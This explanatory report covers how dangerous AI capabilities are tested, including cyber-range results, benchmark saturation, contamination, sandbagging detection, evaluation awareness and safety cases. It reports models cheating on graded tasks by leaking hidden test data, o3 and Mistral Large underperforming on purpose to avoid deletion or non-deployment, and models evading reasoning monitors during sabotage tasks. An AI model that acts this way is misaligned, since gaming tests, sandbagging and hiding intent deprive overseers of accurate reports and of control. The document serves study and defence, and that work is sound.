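Testers can also widen the interval without estimating ρ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by resampling its results at two levels. A program draws a random set of tasks from the test, allowing repeats, then draws random attempts from each chosen task and recalculates the result. AISI repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole tasks lets the interval reflect the luck involved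 in choosing them. The method fails when a model never succeeds, because every resample then gives a score of zero and the interval has no width. Testers then have to go back to the formula for zero successes and use the effective number of attempts.

### A 32-step attack, tested twice

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, was the first to finish. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, meaning a later version of the same model, and published the results in May along with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also used a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial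 equipment:

| Model | Network | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Three successes show that the first version could complete the attack, but they give little indication of how often it would. Even at the interval's lower bound, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

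The increase from three successes with the first version of Mythos Preview to six with the newer checkpoint is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview scored the same, but their true success rates could still differ by 40 points.

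Other results make a real improvement likely. The first version never completed Cooling Tower, while the newer version completed it three times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the newer version as much stronger in cyber ability and the first as very close to GPT-5.5. Its account draws partly on AISI's tests, however.

AISI also reports that the first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 320 steps in ten runs are not independent tests, because a model that gets stuck at one step may never reach the later ones. For the same reason, it matters where a model failed. In Cooling Tower, the first version got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure is almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

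All ten runs used the same simulated network, The Last Ones, so the intervals in the table apply only to repeated attempts at that network with that set-up. It is only one example of a company network, and it has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access. But performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better than the results in the table.

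### When every strong model passes

A test is saturated when strong models score so close to the maximum that it can't show further improvement. A saturated test also can no longer help rule out danger.

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so they no longer helped to rule out that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The company planned to stop using them. It also says that the model had saturated all its current cyber tests, but the model solved only 66% of CyberGym tasks on one attempt and failed two of seven exercises on breaking into a remote server. The claim makes more sense if "saturated" means that the scores are too high to be reassuring, even if they could still rise.

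Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to its tools. At first, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic went back to these five and found that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The card mentions no follow-up with the 11 who gave the reassuring answer, so the corrections could only make the result more reassuring.

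Later system cards rely on comparisons between models. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged the risks from Claude Opus 4.8 to be low partly because it did not go beyond Mythos Preview, and in July it made a similar comparison between Claude Opus 5 and the more capable Claude Fable 5. This kind of comparison can't help assess the risks from a model that is more capable than all its predecessors.

For such models, Anthropic has turned to harder tests and to measurements of its own research. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 cites newer cyber tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, and the blogger thezvi already calls ExploitBench "essentially saturated" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. ExploitGym can still measure improvement, since Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of its 869 tasks, although some of the unsolved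 tasks may be impossible.

According to the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's internal measures of AI research did not show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. Such measures can't saturate, but they can be imprecise. Thezvi reports that METR later estimated the speed-up at Anthropic as 1.88-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That interval includes the threshold of two, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached it. The estimate also concerns an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has since said that it meets the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

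Saturation also disrupts measurements of a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete with a given chance of success. Testers measure length by how long a human expert would take. They typically fit a curve like this one to the results:

P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the time an expert needs for a task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function from the ability formula in the first section. To find h, testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's cyber tasks that take experts more than eight hours, so testers could not tell from the data where the curve starts to fall.

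AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in this test, partly because without a limit the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the results comparable over the years, but it makes them a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do. A report can use these scores to show the trend but may still need a separate test, with a much larger token budget, to judge the danger.

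### Three scores for one cheating model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

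The estimated length at which the model succeeds half the time depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring cheating makes a questionable assumption. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Counting the cheating as failure gives 40%, which assumes that the model could not have solved any of those six honestly. Counting it as success gives 70%, which treats finding the answer key as equal to doing the work. Discarding the six leaves eight successes in 14 attempts, or 57%, which assumes that the remaining tasks are as hard as the original set. They may be easier,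 because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This approach is reasonable, but the judgement no longer rests on METR's own test. It would be better to repair the environment, state the rules more clearly and repeat the affected tasks, since METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

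Reporting the best of many attempts protects a model's score against occasional crashes but makes it more vulnerable to cheating, because one undetected case of cheating can become the score. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had consistently used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test on speeding up code. It also found failures in grading and in the format of submissions. Anthropic thought that these problems did not change the overall picture, partly because it ran 30 trials and usually reported the maximum.

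### Leaked answers and broken tests

A model can also get a high score by remembering answers from its training data, a problem testers call contamination. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated the result. Anthropic tries to remove test answers from the training data but says this is "not an exact science".

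Faulty tasks can lower a model's score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with hidden tests that check whether a model's repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI, which developed this version, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

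The two faults make scores near the top very hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all scored between 80% and 81%. They may have been equally good, or may have solved most of the sound problems and been stuck on the broken ones. A model that later scored 90% might be a better programmer, or it might have memorised what the faulty tests required.

In a safety test, contamination can make a harmless model look dangerous and lead to unnecessary safeguards, while rejecting correct answers can hide a dangerous capability. Anthropic used 45 of the harder SWE-bench problems, which it considered valid, to check whether its models could handle software tasks that take a person several hours. The threshold was 50%, or 22.5 problems, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. If three of the problems it never solved had broken tests, removing them would raise its score from 47.2%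 to 50.6%, above the threshold. The result was too close to the threshold to settle whether the model could handle such tasks, even ignoring the chance involved in choosing 45 problems.

### What a report has to state

Readers can interpret a capability score only if the report also gives:

- the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and whether the score is an average, a maximum or the share of tasks solved at least once;
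- a confidence interval that allows for related tasks;
- the exact version of the model, its scaffold, its token budget and any safeguards that were on;
- the threshold that the developer set before the test, and the scores of human experts or earlier models on the same tasks;
- how testers treated refusals, crashes and cheating, and what the score would be under other reasonable rules;
- how they checked for leaked answers and broken tasks, and how many they found;
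- the main ways in which the test was easier or harder than the real thing, such as the absence of defenders;
- who ran the test and who could block publication. METR, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from sharing conclusions based on confidential information, and said that OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions.

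## Checking whether the model is holding back or recognises the test

The developer's model took control of three of the 20 practice networks, one short of the threshold for stronger safeguards. More attempts would reduce the role of chance, but they wouldn't reveal why the model fails on most of the networks. There are four possible causes:

| Cause | What transcripts tend to show | What raises the score |
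|---|---|---|
| Real inability | Mistakes, often at the same kind of step | Teaching the model the skill |
| Refusal | An open refusal or an excuse | A helpful-only version of the model |
| Poor elicitation | Bugs, missing tools, attempts that ran out of budget | A better set-up |
| Sandbagging | Possibly nothing unusual | In most experiments so far, training on correct examples |

Refusals and poor elicitation usually leave traces that testers can find. Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its ability during a test, may leave none, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an unintentional one.

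In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models faced deletion. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

A developer could also train a model to fail tests, to avoid regulation or a delayed release. A model may even end up hiding an ability without anyone intending it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, suggest two ways this could happen. Training that removes only open refusals might leave a model that underperforms without saying so, and training meant to erase dangerous knowledge might only suppress it.

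### Models with a password

To check whether a detection method works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and at the level of a much weaker model when it doesn't. Because the researchers know the password, they can measure what the model is hiding:

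hidden ability = score with the password − score without it

Suppose a locked model solves 70% of maths problems with the password and 40% without it, so the lock hides 30 percentage points of performance. If testers who don't know the password raise the score to 64%, their method has recovered 24 of those 30 points.

Training on correct answers worked very well. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a worked solution, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from.

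Poor demonstrations worked much less well, even in large numbers. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model became better than Llama but often stayed far below its hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions from those tests.

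Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, was less reliable because the model has to produce some right answers before training can reward them. In one version, each round of training starts from 640 attempts. A locked model that solves 5% of problems would produce about 32 correct answers per round, but one that solves 1 in 10,000 would have only a 6% chance of producing any. In the experiments, this approach recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code but did worse in maths, where the locked models were very bad to begin with.

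Real sandbagging might be harder to undo than a password lock. Researchers usually add the lock to a finished model with a little extra training, which may change the model only superficially. In an experiment on very small models, those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. A locked model has also practised the hidden skill with the password, so that skill may be easier to recover than one a model hides for other reasons.

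### Five models and 240 hours

In work published in December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, used password-locked models in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models. The other team, of three or four testers, had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how the first team had made them.

Two of the five models held back, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking exercises. The first team could show this because both scored at least 10 points higher on at least one test when given their passwords. The other three (Baobab, Maple and Yew) were honest, though some had odd, harmless habits.

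In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second they had 80 more and could also train the models. To win, they had to give each underperforming model at least a 90% probability of holding back and each honest one no more than 50%:

| Model | Truth | Testers' probability, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
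| Cedar | Holding back | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Holding back | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the testers were right only about Oak. They had written that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After the second phase, they were right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak.

The testers would have got three right by calling every model honest. But with only five models, coin tosses would get two or fewer right half the time, so the result doesn't show that the testers did worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues also think the rules probably led the testers to exaggerate their probabilities. In a trial game with simpler models, the testers had done much better in 40 hours, catching one of two underperforming models, suspecting the other and accusing no honest ones.

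The training that exposed Cedar used a single demonstration, a transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a task that Cedar had struggled with. The testers trained Cedar on this transcript many times and kept the version that scored highest on the test. Cedar's score rose above the level it reached with its password, and the gains were largest on the tests where it had been holding back the most.

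Oak escaped detection because the testers ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises. They trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking and became less suspicious. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one correct hacking transcript, and its score rose by about 35 points.

This fits earlier work on passwords, in which Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, but training on a subject outside the lock was not very effective. Oak held back only on hacking, so every other task was outside the lock. Cedar, which held back much more broadly, gained 17 points on hacking after training on a single science question. Developers therefore can't rely on training a model on harmless tasks to reveal a dangerous ability, even though that would be safer and easier.

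### Why removal is easier than detection

Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions after one demonstration. A small reference model that the testers knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the moves it had seen.

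A developer who only wants to remove underperformance can train every model like this and use the higher score. It doesn't matter whether the model had been holding back or had merely lacked a good example. Detection requires the developer to know why the score rose. Suppose 5% of models hold back, and one demonstration produces a large gain in all of them but also in 20% of honest models. The odds formula for alerts gives

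odds of holding back after a large gain = (1/19) × (1/0.2) ≈ 1 to 4

so about four out of five accusations would be wrong.

A larger gain would not show whether the model was holding back. Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration, but its password had unlocked only 13, so the rest must have come from something other than the lock, such as a better approach copied from the demonstration.

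Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks they are testing, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. They still consider detection important, because a model that hid one ability on purpose might also be misleading people in other ways.

Training may not be possible for every task. Nobody can write a reference answer for an open-ended research project, and demonstrations from another model may disrupt the way a model has learned to reason. A model that deliberately resists could also cause problems that a password-locked one doesn't. It might do well whenever it recognises that it is in training and hold back elsewhere, or it might fail so consistently that reinforcement learning has no good attempts to reward.

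The game has other limits, which Taylor and colleagues set out themselves:

- The first team trained the underperformance directly into the models, which therefore never had to reason about when or how to fail. A model that has to work this out may give itself away.
- The models may have had no notion that they were underperforming, and some methods might work better on a model that does.
- Both underperforming models came from the same original, Llama 3.3 70B, and all the tests had clear right answers.
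- Ten models across the two games, and one team of testers, are too few to estimate how often a method succeeds.

The third limit matters most for dangerous-capability tests, many of which involve long projects with no single right answer.

### Reading transcripts, changing prompts and probing activations

Reading transcripts had exposed some obviously deliberate mistakes in the trial game. This time, the testers found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but plenty in those of the honest models. A language model that helped to read the transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the testers expected a more capable model and took its ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging.

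Most of the testers' wrong predictions in the first phase came from tests in which they changed the prompt. They gave the models worked examples and 16 other instructions, including Bible verses. They expected that an irrelevant prompt would not help an honest model, but it often did. Some honest models typically improved more than Cedar, and each responded to different prompts, so the testers could not use the reference model to judge how much improvement was normal.

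Prompting worked better in *The Elicitation Game* than in the auditing game, at least on multiple-choice questions, although fine-tuning was the most reliable method in both studies. Training a model not to refuse helped in the earlier experiments but raised no model's score in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the results differed because earlier researchers used training examples closer to the tests.

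The most promising check in the first phase was a probe on the models' activations. The testers told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, followed this with true or false statements, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. They then ran the probe while the model took the real tests. Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than the reference model's on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise.

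The testers had some reason for not trusting this result enough to act on it. The probe also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives. On Oak it failed a basic check, since its scores didn't rise when the testers openly told the model to underperform, and they rightly ignored its scores for that model. Maple looked deceptive compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. Anomaly detectors have the same problem with their reference sets, but it's harder to fix here because nobody can be sure that a suspect model is behaving normally in the reference conversations.

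### Adding noise to the weights

If holding back depends on a delicate mechanism, random damage might break it before it breaks the ability underneath. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by adding random numbers to a model's weights and repeating the test. They tried 100 strengths of noise, each with five random draws, and calculated

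improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

An honest model should mostly get worse, so its ratio should stay close to 1. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when doing its best | Ratio when holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
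| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | A note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A simple classifier that used only this ratio could tell the two conditions apart with 96% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

The Mistral Large result is the most interesting because nobody told the model to fail. Its instructions were to perform as well as possible, but its input also included a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It solved two thirds of 30 problems. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30, which luck alone is unlikely to explain.

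The ratio is a less reliable guide than the table suggests, because it depends heavily on the starting score. A model that scores 80% can't have a ratio above 1.25, while one that scores 8% could reach 12.5. Tice and colleagues compared each underperforming model with the same model doing its best, which usually started much higher. But testers who see a low score need to know how a weak but honest model would behave. If such a model guesses on 100 four-option questions, and the noise makes it guess afresh every time, the best of 500 runs would probably score around 38%, giving a ratio of about 1.5 through luck alone. Retesting the best noisy version on new questions would remove this inflation.

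Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise after the auditing game and got much weaker results. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding its ability and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. Noise sometimes raised scores even after they had supplied the password. The method also needs hundreds of runs, which is practical for multiple-choice questions but not for a hacking exercise that takes a model several hours. It may still be worth trying when nobody has a correct demonstration to train on, because a noisy version that does well shows directly that the model has the ability, whatever the reason for the original low score.

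### Written reasoning as evidence

The clearest evidence of sandbagging so far comes from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In one failed attempt, Mistral Large wrote that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, so it would give an incorrect one. The two noisy versions that solved every problem made no such remarks.

Finding no admission of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence of honesty than finding one is of sandbagging. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate errors and signs that Opus 4.6 had considered either. Researchers read the flagged transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging.

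Anthropic also looked for signs of holding back that don't depend on what the model writes. If the model started holding back partway through training, later versions should score lower than earlier ones on some tasks. Out of about 200 tasks, eight showed a clear fall. Refusals explained three of these, and Anthropic had ordinary explanations for three more. It did not fully understand the other two, both on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. This check would miss a model that had held back from the beginning, or one whose gains in ability offset the effect of holding back.

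Anthropic concedes that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could escape both checks, but thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing down their intentions. This is less reassuring given the results of another Anthropic test, in which models had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in only 26%.

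A model might also hide information in its choice of words or punctuation. To check for this, Anthropic took 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an earlier version of Opus 4.6 and had another model paraphrase them, which should destroy any hidden code. Anthropic then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two did about equally well on competition maths, so in maths, the only subject tested, most of the useful information was probably in the plain meaning of the text.

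OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

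These results show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI got them mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. The results don't cast doubt on Astra's high cyber scores, since a model can't hide an ability it has demonstrated. But they mean that a transcript with no signs of holding back is weaker evidence that a low score is accurate, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on written reasoning.

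### How often models recognise a test

A model that holds back only during tests first has to recognise them. AISI measured this evaluation awareness over three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the results in February 2026:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
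| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions that it is being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The model became better at recognising tests (from 72% to 80%) while mentioning them less often (from 11% to 2.3%). O'Brien cites this as evidence that the problem is getting harder to detect.

AISI got the 80% figure for Opus 4.6 by asking the model which of two conversations was a test. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the figure resembles an AUROC of 0.80. The 2.3% comes from conversations in which the model could raise the subject but nobody asked. It may have suspected a test in many of them, or it may seldom have considered the question. The two figures therefore don't show that the model knew it was in a test 80% of the time and kept quiet about it. The 45.5% for single conversations is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistook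 real conversations for tests.

How often a model mentions being tested also depends on the test. Apollo Research examined two early versions of Opus 4.6 in January and found that the model often mentioned being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

In May, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, which also tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The effects on its behaviour appeared modest. In July, Anthropic reported that it had found no sandbagging when monitoring Claude Opus 5 during internal use. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model has less reason to hide a dangerous ability in everyday work than in a test designed to find it.

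### What awareness does to a low score

On one view, evaluation awareness makes low scores worthless as evidence of safety, though high scores are still evidence of danger. If a model can recognise a test and fail it convincingly, testers would see it fail whether or not it had the ability. The o3 chemistry test shows that at least one model has acted on a motive to fail, and Astra shows that a model instructed to fail can do so undetected.

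The other view is that recognising a test is no more suspicious in a model than in a student. Many tests are easy to recognise because they contain invented companies or questions with one right answer. A model would also need a motive to hold back and the skill to fail plausibly. It might try harder if it realises it is being graded.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 was holding back because it recognised tests. As with its sleeper-agent probes, it compared the model's activations on two prompts, one describing a simulated test and the other an ordinary conversation, to get a direction that represents being tested. It repeated this with different pairs of prompts to get several directions, then suppressed each one while the model answered questions about biology laboratory work. If the model had been holding back for this reason, its scores should have risen, but they did not change significantly.

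This weakly supports the second view. The biology questions were not the tests Anthropic uses for its safety thresholds, so the model may have had no reason to hide anything. Suppression may also have left much of the awareness in place. In a different test, Anthropic used a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words and still found signs of awareness fairly often after suppression.

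Awareness of being tested had a clearer effect on tests of what the model tends to do. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for simulated tests, Opus 4.6 became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. Its behaviour in the original tests may therefore have been somewhat better than it would be in real use. Anthropic also gives a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in real use as well as in tests.

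If a model may be holding back on a capability test, the developer can train it on correct examples of the task and see whether its score rises. This partial remedy works whether or not the model recognises the test. Tests of behaviour have no equivalent, because training the model to behave well in the test would only teach it what the testers want to see.

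## Deciding what the results allow

The developer with the practice networks now has to decide whether to release the model. To justify a release, the developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use has to be specific, because a case for giving customers access through the developer's servers doesn't cover publishing the weights.

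Capability tests can support the claim that the model cannot do serious harm, while monitoring supports the claim that the developer would notice and stop harm that the model can do.

### The argument from inability

According to Barnett and Thiergart, safety cases often assume that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it didn't show in tests, and that warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does. For the gang that wants to attack a hospital group, the full argument has four premises:

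1. The tasks stand for the threat. A model that can't take over the practice networks couldn't help the gang take over a hospital's network.
2. The elicitation was adequate. Nobody the developer is worried about could get much more out of the model than the testers did.
3. The score is below the threshold by a stated margin, which covers chance and modest improvements in method.
4. Nothing that happens after release will close the margin.

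If any premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the argument no longer shows it.

| Premise | What supports it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks stand for the threat | Security experts agree that the tasks are easier than the real step | Another route to the same harm, such as talking an employee into revealing a password |
| The elicitation was adequate | Testers used a helpful-only model and fine-tuning, and a second team couldn't raise the score | An outsider gets a much higher score, or the model turns out to have held back |
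| The score is below the threshold by a margin | The top of the confidence interval, plus an allowance for better methods, is under the threshold | The tasks overlap, or the score rises sharply when testers treat refusals differently |
| Nothing will close the margin | The weights are secure, and the developer controls tools and fine-tuning | Somebody steals the weights, or the developer adds a powerful tool |

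The developer's case fails because the results leave no margin below the 20% threshold. Three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of up to 38%. If the model had taken over 5 of 100 unrelated networks, the upper limit would be about 11%. Adding 5 points to allow for better methods would give 16%, 4 points below the threshold.

A case with four fairly safe premises can still be shaky. If d₁ to d₄ are the chances that each premise is false, then

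P(all four are true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

If the developer has a 10% doubt about each of the four premises, it can count on only a 60% chance that all of them are true, or 66% if the doubts are independent. To guarantee a 95% chance, the doubts can't add up to more than 5%, or just over 1% per premise. More practice networks can reduce the doubt about the margin that far, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone 99% sure that no outsider will find a better way to use the model.

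OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a real inability argument, about biology. OpenAI treats Astra as High, meaning that it could help novices with known threats, but not as Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. It used four tests for the Critical level:

| What Astra had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
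|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells through various mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Readers can see the margins, which many reports don't show. But OpenAI says three of the thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The protein test is easier than designing something new, as a test for ruling out an ability should be. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.30 on that test, so two more gains as large as the one since then would bring a model to the threshold.

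The premise about elicitation is the weakest. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging, so finding no sign of sandbagging in the biology test transcripts does little to support this premise.

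How evaluators score refusals can also decide the result. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold. Counting its refusals as successes raised the score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure as a conservative upper bound.

### Where monitoring enters

When a model passes the tests, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to cause the harm, and has to argue that its safeguards will prevent it. Anomaly detection can help by flagging attacks that don't resemble the examples a guard model learned from. It is also useful while the inability argument still holds, because an unfamiliar kind of use may show that the practice tasks no longer represent what people do with the model.

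A detector can't support the safety case alone. The best monitor on MOOD missed more than half of the harmful conversations. The most important number for the safety case is recall on kinds of harm that nobody has imagined, and the developer can't measure that in advance. An alert also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff failed to act on one two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

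Other safeguards help, but attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose refusals stop 90% of the gang's attempts and a monitor catches half of the rest, so 5% get through. If the gang makes 20 independent attempts from new accounts, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If the wording that gets past the refusals always gets past the monitor too, the chance is 88%.

A monitor is more likely to catch an attacker who needs help many times. If it has an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful exchange, it would miss ten in a row about once in 1,000 times. OpenAI makes a similar argument about biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored advice. The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where one working attack program may be enough.

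Monitoring also has to cover harm that a model starts on its own, and for this developers rely heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. Redwood Research argues that such tests are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. Models probably recognise many of the tests, and testers may not have found the full extent of a model's ability to act covertly. So a developer that can no longer claim its model is unable to cause harm can't simply claim instead that the model behaves well.

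### How OpenAI decided on Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, strengthened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it was sensible to take these steps before the evidence was complete.

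On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. This is the main evidence from its announcement and the system card:

| Test | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 100% | Astra may have learned about the flaws in training |
| A new version with 20 recently disclosed flaws | Far more successful attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, using two previously unknown flaws along the way | Covers a single engine |
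| Attack on a widely used, hardened browser | A working attack after 29 hours, and one on the official release after 12 more | The first version lacked some protections |
| Attack on a hardened operating system | A route from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours | Covers a single system |
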